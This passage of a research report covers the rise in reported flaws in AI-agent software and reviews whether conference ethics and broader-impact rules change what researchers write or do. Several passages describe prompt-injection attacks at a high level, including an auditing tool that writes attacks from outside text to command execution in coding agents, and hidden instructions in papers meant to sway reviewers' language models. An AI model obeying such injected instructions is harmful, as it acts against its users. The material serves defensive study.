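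Much of the 2026 rise must come from more searching. Lbath and colleagues looked at severe flaws that were at least ten years old, and so already present in 2025, in software where they could date the code. From July to October 2026, finders reported these flaws 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025.

Firefox shows the same effect over a shorter period. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that Firefox's developers released 76 security fixes in March and 423 in April, and that they attributed the increase to searching with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. A decline in code quality could not explain so large an increase in one month.

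AI's share of the searching is harder to measure. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* presents a chart by the research group Epoch AI in which severe flaws reported by 21 organisations rise from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But reports on GitHub had been rising since January, so that model cannot explain the whole increase. Lbath and colleagues counted 268 CVE records in 2025 that credit an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 between January and October 2026. Such records made up less than 3% of the total in every quarter, but the real share is probably higher because most records name no tool. Among records that name a finder, the share of credits going to people or groups with no earlier credit rose from 51% in 2025 to 70% in 2026.

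The number of flaws in new code may also have risen. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues traced 22 of their 50 vulnerabilities to versions released in 2024 and another eight to the first half of 2025, and they interpret this as security problems accumulating quickly. The pattern could also reflect the larger number of projects and releases by then, or heavier searching of recent versions. None of these studies ran one auditing tool, with the same settings, on every past release of a framework. If such a test found more flaws in later releases, search effort could not explain the increase.

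### What automated auditing can find

Tools that could run such a test now exist. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that audits an agent from its source code. It maps the agent's components and the calls between them, then marks known or suspected weaknesses and the safeguards around them. It then looks for paths from where outside text enters to a dangerous operation, such as running a command. For each path, it writes an attack, works it into a realistic conversation with the agent, and checks whether a security violation happens.

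The tool found 44 vulnerabilities in five popular coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and triggered all of them. Twelve had CVE numbers by the time of the paper. Auditing each agent took about 40 minutes on average.

The tool proposed about 14 attack paths per agent and confirmed just under nine. Reporting every suspicious path would have sent maintainers many problems that they could not reproduce. Confirmation makes these 44 findings more informative than a list of warnings from a code scanner, but they cover only the five projects chosen for auditing. Another agent may have no such entries in 2026 because nobody spent 40 minutes auditing it.

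### One project supplied a third of the AI advisories

PraisonAI shows how much concentrated auditing can change the totals. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore* analysed all 1,352 GitHub-reviewed advisories for Python packages from the first half of 2026. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database, so it benefits if readers find the public records alarming or incomplete. The count is still a useful lead because GitHub's curators had checked the advisories and the count excludes withdrawn ones.

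Costa classed 347 of the advisories as concerning AI software, and 120 of those belong to PraisonAI. GitHub published 38 of them on a single day, 18 June. Many of the write-ups share a style, tracing an attack through numbered lines of code, and Costa inferred from this that they came from a systematic audit. The records do not show whether AI carried it out.

Costa finds that even without PraisonAI, monthly AI advisories nearly tripled, from 16 in January to 47 in June. But advisories for other Python packages were rising too, and Costa's published figures suggest that the AI share without PraisonAI changed less dramatically than the count.

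| Python advisories, January–June 2026 | With PraisonAI | Without PraisonAI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advisories | 347 | 227 |
| AI share of all advisories | 26% | 18% |
| AI advisories with a high or critical rating | 71% | About 65% |
| AI share in June | 34% | At most about 22% |

The AI share in January was 16%. PraisonAI therefore accounts for most of the apparent doubling, though AI advisories outside that project still grew somewhat faster than non-AI advisories. They also remain more severe than other Python advisories, 45% of which were rated high or critical.

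The number of entries also depends on who keeps the list. Costa counts 76 advisories for the main PraisonAI package, and the rest of the 120 affect only its sister packages. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for PraisonAI in pypi*, a public index, had 67 entries for the main package about a month after the June batch, which is close enough to support Costa's figure. Corgea, a security company, lists 100, but 17 of those have titles beginning "Duplicate Advisory", and the other 83 contain only 53 different CVE numbers. Three of the 53 appear to describe the same problem, a server that ignores its API-key option.

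Studies that start from CVE records avoid some of this duplication, but they miss advisories that have no CVE number. In Costa's data, a fifth of the AI advisories have none, compared with a tenth of the others.

Incomplete fixes also add entries to the advisory records. Five titles in the Ecosyste.ms list describe an incomplete fix or a way around an earlier one. At least one other advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (2026), describes an incomplete fix for a flaw that let strangers read files through PraisonAI's server. A project can therefore receive a second advisory for the same weakness, in which case the exposure window calculated from the first one ends too early.

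PraisonAI's 120 advisories do not show that it is the least secure agent framework. LangChain and its related packages had six in the same half-year, but researchers had been looking for flaws in LangChain since early 2023, and its maintainers had removed or repaired much of the riskiest code. All 120 PraisonAI advisories list a fixed version. A developer choosing between the two would learn more from what each framework exposes by default and which flaws remain in its current version than from the number of advisories.

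### Have fixes and attacks become faster?

So far, the measured delays have changed much less than the number of reports. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on only 28 fixed cases.

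Those medians leave out reports that nobody has fixed, so a median can stay steady while unfixed flaws accumulate. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that finders sent them in bulk. About a fifth of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time.

Sources disagree about whether attacks now follow disclosure more quickly. Sysdig, which published a timeline of the PraisonAI attempts, describes exploitation within hours of disclosure as an emerging norm and cites Langflow as a recent example. Lbath and colleagues found no such shift in CISA's catalogue. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The Next Web reports a similar conclusion from the company VulnCheck, which logged 495 exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and saw no surge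 in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerability discovery.

Both can be right, because more disclosures will produce more fast attacks even if the typical delay stays the same. Sysdig can also observe attempts that never meet CISA's standard of evidence. For someone running an agent server on the public internet, the fast cases matter more than the median delay, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

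A fix also protects only those who install it, and the rest remain at risk after the exposure window closes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues checked 63,243 language-model services reachable from the internet and found that 45.6% were running a version with at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Three popular projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services.

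## Did broader-impact requirements change what machine-learning authors do?

Broader-impact requirements made machine-learning authors write more about the effects of their work on society. There is less evidence that the requirements made them think harder, and very little that the requirements changed their research or code. In the rules described below, no conference asks authors for a threat model, even when they release software that acts on a user's machine.

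### The NeurIPS requirement and the checklist that replaced it

The main experiment was at NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, which required every 2020 submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, covering possible good and bad consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that authors could write that the question did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. Reviewers had to check whether the section was adequate, but the organisers would not reject a paper solely because of it.

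A separate ethics review had more force. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

Only thirteen of more than 9,400 submissions reached the advisers, but that number does not measure how many raised ethical problems, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews were not passed on. The figures also do not show how many of the seven conditions changed any research. Removing a dataset changes the research, while revising the impact section may change only the text.

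The separate section lasted one year. The 2021 program chairs replaced it with a checklist (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*). Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where to discuss it. The checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics and social effects. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. They could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification.

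The chairs preferred a "yes" but said that a "no" was acceptable in some cases and not a reason to reject a paper. They told reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. Their examples included security considerations, disinformation, surveillance and the environmental impact of training large models. Ethics review continued, but its reviewers could only advise. The chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

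The discussion of harms now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Authors could use the extra page for another experiment instead.

### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their mean length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

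About 10% of papers opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply. Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and found 74 of them ambiguous. They counted 45 of those as opting out. Counting none would lower the share to about 7%, and counting all 74 would raise it to about 11%.

A paper's subject made much more difference. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2% of application papers. The other theory authors wrote something even though the organisers had told them they could decline. They may have found the question worthwhile, or thought a paragraph was safer than an empty section.

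The statements tended to emphasize positive effects. On average, they contained 4.6 words similar in meaning to "positive" and 3.6 similar in meaning to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this measure crude, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues' close reading of 300 of the statements supports the finding. Some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any.

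In the same reading, bias appeared in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. These are mostly ways a model can treat people badly or make mistakes. Someone attacking the user through the software is a different kind of harm, and "security" is not among the 30 most common words that Ashurst and colleagues linked to societal impact. "Adversarial" is, but machine-learning authors also use it for training methods in which two models compete.

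### How much thought went into the statements

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers online about their experience of the requirement. Of the 50 respondents, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Most of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 wrote it with help only from their co-authors.

More than three quarters of those who submitted believed that the statement played no part in the decision on their paper. An author who expects nobody to judge the statement has little reason to spend a day on it. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, but 16 of the 37 were confident or very confident that theirs was.

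Some respondents valued the exercise because it made researchers reflect on the effects of their work. Others felt unqualified, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected the statements to become a formality once authors could look at earlier papers for inspiration.

Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through social media, email lists and online research groups, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence that the requirement prompted some authors to reflect than of how many it affected. Someone who already knew the risks could write a thoughtful paragraph in two hours.

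### Checklist answers that everyone can read

Later evidence comes from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology and use a checklist that draws heavily on the NeurIPS one. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that every accepted paper would be published with its completed checklist, starting with EMNLP, one of the association's main conferences.

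*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these papers. For every submission, authors must answer whether they discussed any potential risks of their work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed such risks.

The 53% figure appears to combine "no" with "not applicable". The study mentions 223 "no" answers to this question among the main conference's 1,809 papers, or about 12%, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable". "Not applicable" may be a fair answer for some papers, such as one on the grammar of a dead language, but it is harder to accept for more than a third of the papers at a language technology conference.

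Many authors gave little explanation. About one in six of those who answered "no" on risks left the reason blank. Across all the questions, 44.9% of the "no" answers that needed a reason gave none or gave one of ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a rough guide to quality. Long answers can be evasive, and "We release no software, data or models" is a complete answer in seven words.

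The contradictions are stronger evidence of carelessness. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), the authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a follow-up that made sense only after a "yes". For example, some said they had neither used nor created data, code or models, and then said they had documented them. The study's abstract gives a lower rate of 6%, but the count of 281 supports the higher one.

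A "yes" on the checklist can also be misleading, because some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. A reviewer would notice this only by reading that section, and many checklists cite several sections for one question.

The gap between the 53% and the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020 may reflect differences between the two forms more than a decline in authors' effort. Papers on language had some of the longest NeurIPS statements in 2020, averaging 223 words even without the GPT-3 paper. But a NeurIPS statement that listed only benefits counted as taking part, whereas the ACL question covers only risks. It is also more awkward to leave a compulsory section blank than to select "not applicable" with one click.

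### What authors changed after an ethics flag

The most direct evidence on whether research changed comes from ICLR, the conference that published ReAct and MetaGPT. ICLR makes all submissions and reviews public, even for rejected papers, so outsiders can follow a project after its rejection. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) did this in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* for papers that a reviewer had flagged for ethics review.

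Nishi and colleagues searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, probably in part because the conference grew. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers looked for later public versions, checked the likely matches by hand and kept 446. They then compared the part of each paper that had caused the concern with the same part of the later version.

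| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 substantive changes included removing information that identified people, restricting access to data, obtaining consent and adding safety evaluations. The flags may not have caused all of these changes. For example, authors might have added a safety evaluation anyway, or another reviewer might have asked for it on technical grounds.

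Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might never mention it. Of the 25 authors invited to an interview, three agreed. One described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip.

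The 17% figure may understate the effect of flags. It excludes the 641 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy reviewers. It also excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the largest change. Still, most authors who kept working on a flagged paper after it was rejected or withdrawn did not change the research.

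Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer could then consider the same concern without seeing the old scores. The group also proposes an early review, before researchers collect their data and run most of their experiments.

### The missing comparison

The studies measure different things, and none compares similar papers with and without a broader-impact requirement.

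| Evidence | Can it show more text? | Can it show more thought? | Can it show changed research or code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashurst and colleagues, 2020 statements | Yes | No | No |
| Abuhamad and Rheault, survey | No | Partly, from authors' own accounts | No |
| NeurIPS 2020 ethics review figures | No | No | Only where authors removed data |
| Jinnath and Zhao, checklists | Partly, from authors' answers | No | No |
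| Nishi and colleagues, resubmissions | Yes | Partly, from three interviews | Yes, but seldom the reason |

A better study of the 2020 rule would use a second conference as a comparison. One candidate is the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which introduced its own requirement later. Let $N$ be the share of NeurIPS papers with some feature, and $I$ the share of ICML papers with it. The estimated effect of the rule is

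$$(N_{2020} - N_{2019}) - (I_{2020} - I_{2019})$$

Suppose the feature is a paragraph on possible misuse, and its share rises from 20% to 70% at NeurIPS and from 20% to 30% at ICML. The estimate is 40 percentage points, because 10 of the 50 points would probably have come without the rule. If the feature is instead released code that asks the user before running a command, and its share rises from 10% to 14% at NeurIPS and from 10% to 13% at ICML, the estimate is one point. As these invented numbers illustrate, a rule could greatly change the text of papers and barely affect their code.

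This method has a weakness because many researchers submit to both conferences. They might carry a habit formed under the NeurIPS rule over to ICML, and the subtraction would then remove part of the effect. A study would need to follow individual authors as well as conferences.

### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist and rejects papers that omit it without sending them to review, but it tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not grounds for rejection. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers does not require a section called "broader impacts", and lets authors discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper within the page limit.

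Two recent papers that include the checklist show how much freedom this leaves. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" to the question on positive and negative impacts, explaining that it briefly mentions a benefit and does not address negative effects. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026), a study of existing image models, answers "not applicable" because it releases no new model or data that could lead directly to an application. Both answers are clear and probably harmless for papers of that kind, but authors releasing an agent that runs shell commands could choose the same options.

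ICML, by contrast, requires a separate impact statement, which does not count towards the page limit. But it also supplies a statement that authors may copy word for word if the effects of their work are well established in the field. This statement says that the work has many potential societal consequences, none of which the authors need to highlight. A nearly identical version was in use by February 2024, when the blog post *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) quoted it.

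Reviewers have more power at ICML than the ready-made text suggests. In its 2026 review form, ICML asks whether the authors adequately discussed potential negative societal impact. The two highest scores are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and reviewers can give the lowest score to papers that have them. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers advise the program chairs, who make the decisions.

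The ACL venues use a published checklist and expect the paper itself to cover societal effects. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to discuss the work's limitations and "any potential positive or negative societal impacts". ICLR's reviewers can flag a paper under one of six ethics categories, and anyone can see whether they did because ICLR publishes the reviews.

### Habit or boilerplate?

Supporters can defend these requirements even though most statements are short. Prunkl and colleagues argue that authors know the technical limits of their work better than most outsiders, so they may spot a risk before a regulator or a journalist does. Being asked about impacts every year could lead researchers to consider harm when they choose a project. A written statement also gives reviewers something to challenge.

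Ashurst and colleagues add that one year, with little official guidance, was too short a trial. This is a reasonable objection to judging the 2020 rule by its average statement, because habits take time to form. The survey respondents most often asked for examples, and few existed in the first year.

Critics reply that the rules reward generic text. A specific admission, such as that an agent can delete a user's files, takes effort to write and gives a reviewer a reason to object. A vague paragraph about AI's effects carries almost no risk. Telling reviewers to reward honesty helps only if authors believe reviewers will do it. Prunkl and colleagues, who see benefits in the requirement, also warn that a weak statement can falsely reassure readers.

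An earlier trial in nanoscience partly supports the critics. Prunkl and colleagues report that a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list environmental, health and societal risks. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

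That result suggests a problem with the question as much as with the people answering it. A question about what research might do to society has no obvious stopping point, and a graduate student in machine learning has little training in how to answer it. The person who wrote a program can already answer a narrower question, such as whether it runs code with the user's permissions.

The critics have the stronger case on present evidence, at least for software security. The benefits that supporters expect are plausible, but nobody in these studies has measured a lasting habit, whereas empty reasons and contradictory answers are documented. When research did change, someone had usually named a concern first, while an open-ended broader-impact question leaves authors to think of the concern themselves.

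### No rule asks for a threat model

Of these conferences, NeurIPS comes closest to asking for a security analysis, in a clause of its Code of Ethics. Under that clause, researchers should consider whether applications of their work could "open security vulnerabilities" when deployed and, if so, take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection. A framework that runs model-written code plainly falls under this clause, and an author who followed it carefully would produce much of a threat model.

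The checklist does little to make that happen. Its question is whether the research conforms to the whole Code of Ethics, and the sequential-testing paper justified its "yes" by repeating that the research conforms. For a statistics paper, that is probably all there is to say. Framework developers could write the same sentence without having read the security clause, and a reviewer would see no difference.

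The page-summarising framework from the first section would easily meet the broader-impact requirement, because its authors could truthfully answer "yes" to the question on societal impact without mentioning an attacker.

The guidance for ethics reviewers also focuses on other risks. In its 2024 guidance, NeurIPS gave autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples of safety and security concerns. In those cases the technology's user does the harm, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. ICML has a "Privacy and Security" category, but its example is personally identifiable information. A reviewer worried about a missing sandbox could tick that box, though nothing on the form indicates that the category covers such problems.

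The ACL checklist has six questions about the data, code and models that researchers use or create. They cover credit, licences, intended use, personal or offensive content, documentation and statistics. Researchers could answer all six in full for an agent framework without stating what the software can do to the computer it runs on.

A stricter conference rule would still not cover LangChain, OpenClaw and other frameworks released without a peer-reviewed paper.

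NeurIPS and ICML take prompt injection seriously as a threat to their own reviewing. Both forbid authors from hiding instructions in a paper that could sway a language model used by a reviewer, and ICML's chairs run software to detect them. Hiding such instructions can get a submission rejected, but neither conference asks agent-framework authors what happens when their agent reads hidden instructions.

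## What do computer security venues require, and do authors comply?

Reviewers at computer security conferences expect a threat model. USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, asks for one in its written rules when a paper concerns the security of machine learning. The written rules on research ethics are longer and stricter. Authors include an ethics section when omitting it can get a paper rejected. The published counts stop in 2024 and cannot show whether the newest rules have changed any research.

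### Two norms that are easy to confuse

Readers need a threat model to judge a security claim. For example, the claim that a defence stops prompt injection could mean that it stops a stranger who can edit one web page and knows nothing about the agent, or that it stops someone who has studied the defence and can try a thousand variations. The second claim is much stronger, and a reviewer who doesn't know which one a paper is making can't tell whether the experiments support it.

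An ethics analysis covers the harm researchers might cause by doing or publishing their work, for example by deceiving people in an experiment or describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it. A team could describe its attacker perfectly and still act unethically by attacking a live shopping site without permission.

### Where the threat-model rule is written down

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) has a section on machine learning security and privacy. It says authors should provide a threat model that covers the attackers they have in mind, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. It also lists prompt injection among the attacks that papers may study.

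The threat-model rule is weaker than the conference's ethics rule. USENIX says authors "should" provide a threat model but "MUST" discuss ethics, and only the ethics discussion appears in its summary of requirements that lead to desk rejection (rejection without review). The threat-model rule is also in the machine-learning section, so authors in other areas have to know from custom that a threat model is expected.

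The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS, another of the four, has parts for ethics and for access to code and data but none for a threat model. The template shows the minimum that authors must keep in a submission. The omission may make little difference in practice, since a specialist reviewer can ask for a missing threat model even without a rule. But a newcomer from machine learning would learn of the expectation only from the reviews.

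### Threat models that ignore attacks on the model

Security researchers don't always meet the standard themselves. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten common faults in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences within ten years. The papers apply machine learning to problems such as detecting malware. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed it with a third. An inappropriate threat model was at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

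The fault found in half the papers is a failure to consider attacks on the learning system itself, not necessarily the lack of any threat model. A paper on malware detection, for example, could describe criminals and their methods at length without considering that they might alter their programs to evade the new detector. Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers usually assume an attacker who targets the proposed system and adapts to it, and they regard evaluation against such an attacker as mandatory in security research. AutoGen's test of its Safeguard agent had much the same gap, since it included unsafe code but no reported attempts to deceive the agent.

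The exact share is uncertain because the team chose the 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random. The team also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 replied, covering 13 of the papers. On average across the ten faults, they agreed with the findings 63% of the time. That is reasonable support from people with an interest in disagreeing, but it leaves room for dispute about individual papers.

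*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security, published in 2023 and 2024 at leading security and software-engineering conferences. Three of its researchers had also worked on the earlier study. Every paper had at least one of nine faults, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults they contained. The nine faults concern data, prompts and evaluation, so the study can't show whether threat models have improved since the earlier one.

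Two of the nine faults nevertheless affect claims about agent security, and each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers. One is testing one model and drawing conclusions about others, and the other is failing to identify the exact version tested. In their own experiments, Evertz and colleagues found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks varied with its version and with how much its developers had compressed it. A framework paper could therefore describe the attacker well and still report a result that holds for only one version of one model.

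### How a Linux experiment led to ethics committees

The best-known ethics failure in recent security research involved a paper that defined its attacker fairly clearly. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix a minor problem in open-source software but introduce a hard-to-spot bug. They assumed the attacker would submit only patches that changed a few lines and added no features. They then sent several patches to Linux kernel developers from anonymous email accounts. Three contained bugs, and the developers accepted none of them.

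The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) accepted the paper for 2021. In a statement on the case, IEEE S&P (2021) acknowledges that its reviewers missed the ethical problem. Four reviewers read the paper and placed it in the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody pursued it. The committee didn't discuss the paper at its online meeting because all four had recommended acceptance.

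People objected when the authors posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020. The conference chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board, which reviews research on human subjects. The board decided the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

In April 2021 the whole committee investigated and found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment and that the study did not follow the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research. The committee believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on a retraction. They wrote that they had studied the kernel community without appropriate consent and approval.

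IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee for 2022, modelled on the review process at ICLR and similar conferences. Reviewers would be able to tick a box to flag an ethical concern, and the committee would examine every flagged paper regardless of its technical merit. This addressed an earlier failure, in which one reviewer's concern was overlooked among favourable scores.

USENIX Security also formed an ethics committee for 2022, and NDSS, another of the four leading conferences, now has one. CCS leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues presented at CCS in November 2026, traces this history through 99 calls for papers and 20 interviews. According to the interviewees, the committees make recommendations and the conference chairs decide. According to the 2021 announcement, however,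 the new committee could reject papers itself.

The Linux case accelerated a change that had already begun. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call in 2013, and the other three venues had done so by 2017. Nine of the 20 interviewees brought up the Linux paper when explaining why ethics had become more important, though one called it only a catalyst. Several also cited the venues' growth, which meant committees could no longer discuss every submission in one room.

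USENIX reports in a public statement that the 2023 committees had significant ethical concerns about some experiments in one submission but accepted it after revisions. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed liked the openness of such statements. Others worried that the statements set a bad precedent, or that readers would miss them because copies of the paper circulate online without them.

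### What authors wrote before discussion was mandatory

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) provides the most careful count of ethics discussions, based on a reading of all 1,154 papers published at the four conferences in 2024.

| Ethics discussion in 2024 papers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 839 | 73% |
| In a dedicated section | 270 | 23% |
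| Elsewhere in the paper | 45 | 4% |

In 2024 the conferences recommended a discussion where it was relevant but did not require one, so the 839 papers did not necessarily break a rule. Most of them presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding vulnerabilities, without studying people or reporting specific flaws.

Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics. Judging by the figures, only 213 (21%) of the other 1,038 did. Authors usually wrote about ethics when the connection was obvious. Relying on them to see the connection can fail, as it did with the Linux researchers, who did not realise that they were experimenting on people.

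Sri Ramulu and colleagues separately found that 257 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Of the topics in security ethics, disclosure is the most relevant to framework users because it affects whether maintainers hear about a flaw before attackers do. But a mention can be a single sentence, and the study did not cover when researchers contacted the maintainers or whether a fix followed.

Earlier counts suggest growth, but they used different methods, so the trend is unreliable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Ethics in Security Research* (2022), found ethical considerations in 621 of 6,078 papers (10.2%) from 2003 to 2021. Their sample included the same four conferences and one on internet measurement. They searched for keywords and read the matches, whereas Sri Ramulu and colleagues assessed every paper by hand. For 2024, a keyword search by Hantke and colleagues found 22.3%, five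 percentage points below the share found by reading. Some of the apparent rise from 10.2% to 27% will therefore come from the change of method.

Hantke and colleagues' own series, which uses one method throughout, shows that ethics terms were rare in the late 2000s and common by 2024. They found no clear change in the trend after a conference first mentioned ethics in its call for papers. They also caution that the increase could come from a larger share of papers on human behaviour, which normally discuss ethics. The series is therefore weak evidence that the early, optional rules had much effect by themselves.

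### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four venues to require an ethics section in every paper. In the August 2024 version of its call for papers, USENIX (2024) told all authors that they must "consider" the ethics of their work, and it later changed this to "consider and discuss". Its submission policies required the section either in the main text or on an extra page.

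Many authors were unprepared for the rule. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of the year's two submission cycles, mainly because of missing ethics sections. This figure must refer to rejections on formal grounds, since leading conferences reject far more than a fifth of papers on their merits. It shows that the organisers enforced the rule, but it doesn't reliably measure how carefully authors considered ethics, because someone who had thought hard about ethics could still have forgotten the section.

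The 2026 rules are more specific about what authors must write. In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX encouraged authors to consider everyone the research might affect, but said they did not have to follow the guidelines precisely. For 2026, USENIX expects a stakeholder analysis, or a justification for using another method. A stakeholder is anyone the research might affect, including the researchers and society at large. In the analysis, authors identify the stakeholders, explain how the research and its publication could affect each of them, describe what they did to reduce the harm and what harm remains, and justify their decisions to do the work and to publish it.

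| | USENIX Security 2025 | USENIX Security 2026 | CCS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write about ethics? | All authors | All authors | Authors whose papers raise ethical concerns |
| Where? | In the main text or on an extra page | In a separate appendix of up to one page | In a separate section outside the page limit |
| What must it cover? | Ethical considerations, with guidelines that authors may depart from | A stakeholder analysis or a justified alternative | Risks against benefits, and steps to reduce harm |

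The USENIX Security 2026 chairs may desk-reject a paper whose ethics appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors must also attest that they have read the guidelines and believe their research and their plans for it are ethical. Approval from a university review board isn't enough, because such boards are not expected to understand security research. Many researchers also have no suitable board. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues of 248 people, mostly in China, only 6% said their institution's board could advise on security research.

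ACM CCS refers authors to the USENIX policy for detailed guidance but requires an ethics section only when the work raises ethical questions, for instance because it studies people, handles their data or analyses flaws in systems already in use. Papers that raise no such questions, such as a mathematical proof, can omit the section. But authors must first recognise that their work raises an ethical concern. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees supported requiring the section in every paper, arguing that the worst problems occur in papers whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable."

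Smaller conferences have borrowed rules from the leading ones. *Ethics and Etiquette*, from the 2025 edition of Financial Cryptography and Data Security, makes authors responsible for providing clear evidence that their work follows ethical standards. It takes or adapts these guidelines from IEEE S&P. A rule can therefore apply to authors who never submit to the conference that wrote it, though the conference that borrows it may not enforce it.

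### The missing count for 2025 and 2026

No one has yet published a count comparing papers from before and after the USENIX requirement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues covered only 2024. Hantke and colleagues ended their keyword series in 2024 because ethics terms in later USENIX papers would no longer show that authors had chosen to discuss ethics or that a reviewer had asked them to.

In 2024, 28.3% of USENIX Security papers contained ethics terms. If every 2025 paper had an ethics section, that figure would rise by about 72 percentage points, but only because the organisers rejected papers without one. Extending the series to 2025 would therefore show little about whether authors had redesigned their experiments or pasted in the same paragraph.

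A useful comparison would measure something that the rule doesn't automatically produce. Researchers could collect papers that report vulnerabilities from USENIX Security and from a conference with looser rules, in both 2024 and 2026. For each paper, they could record whether it gives the date its authors told the maintainers, and whether a fix existed at publication. If timely disclosure increased much more at USENIX Security, the rule would be a plausible cause, though the difference might also arise because authors who disliked the rule submitted elsewhere.

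### Reflection, resentment and copied text

Interviews are the best evidence so far on how authors respond. Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior researchers and ten junior ones, most of them doctoral students, between April 2025 and January 2026. More than half said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One researcher had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference and was using that analysis as a starting point for later papers.

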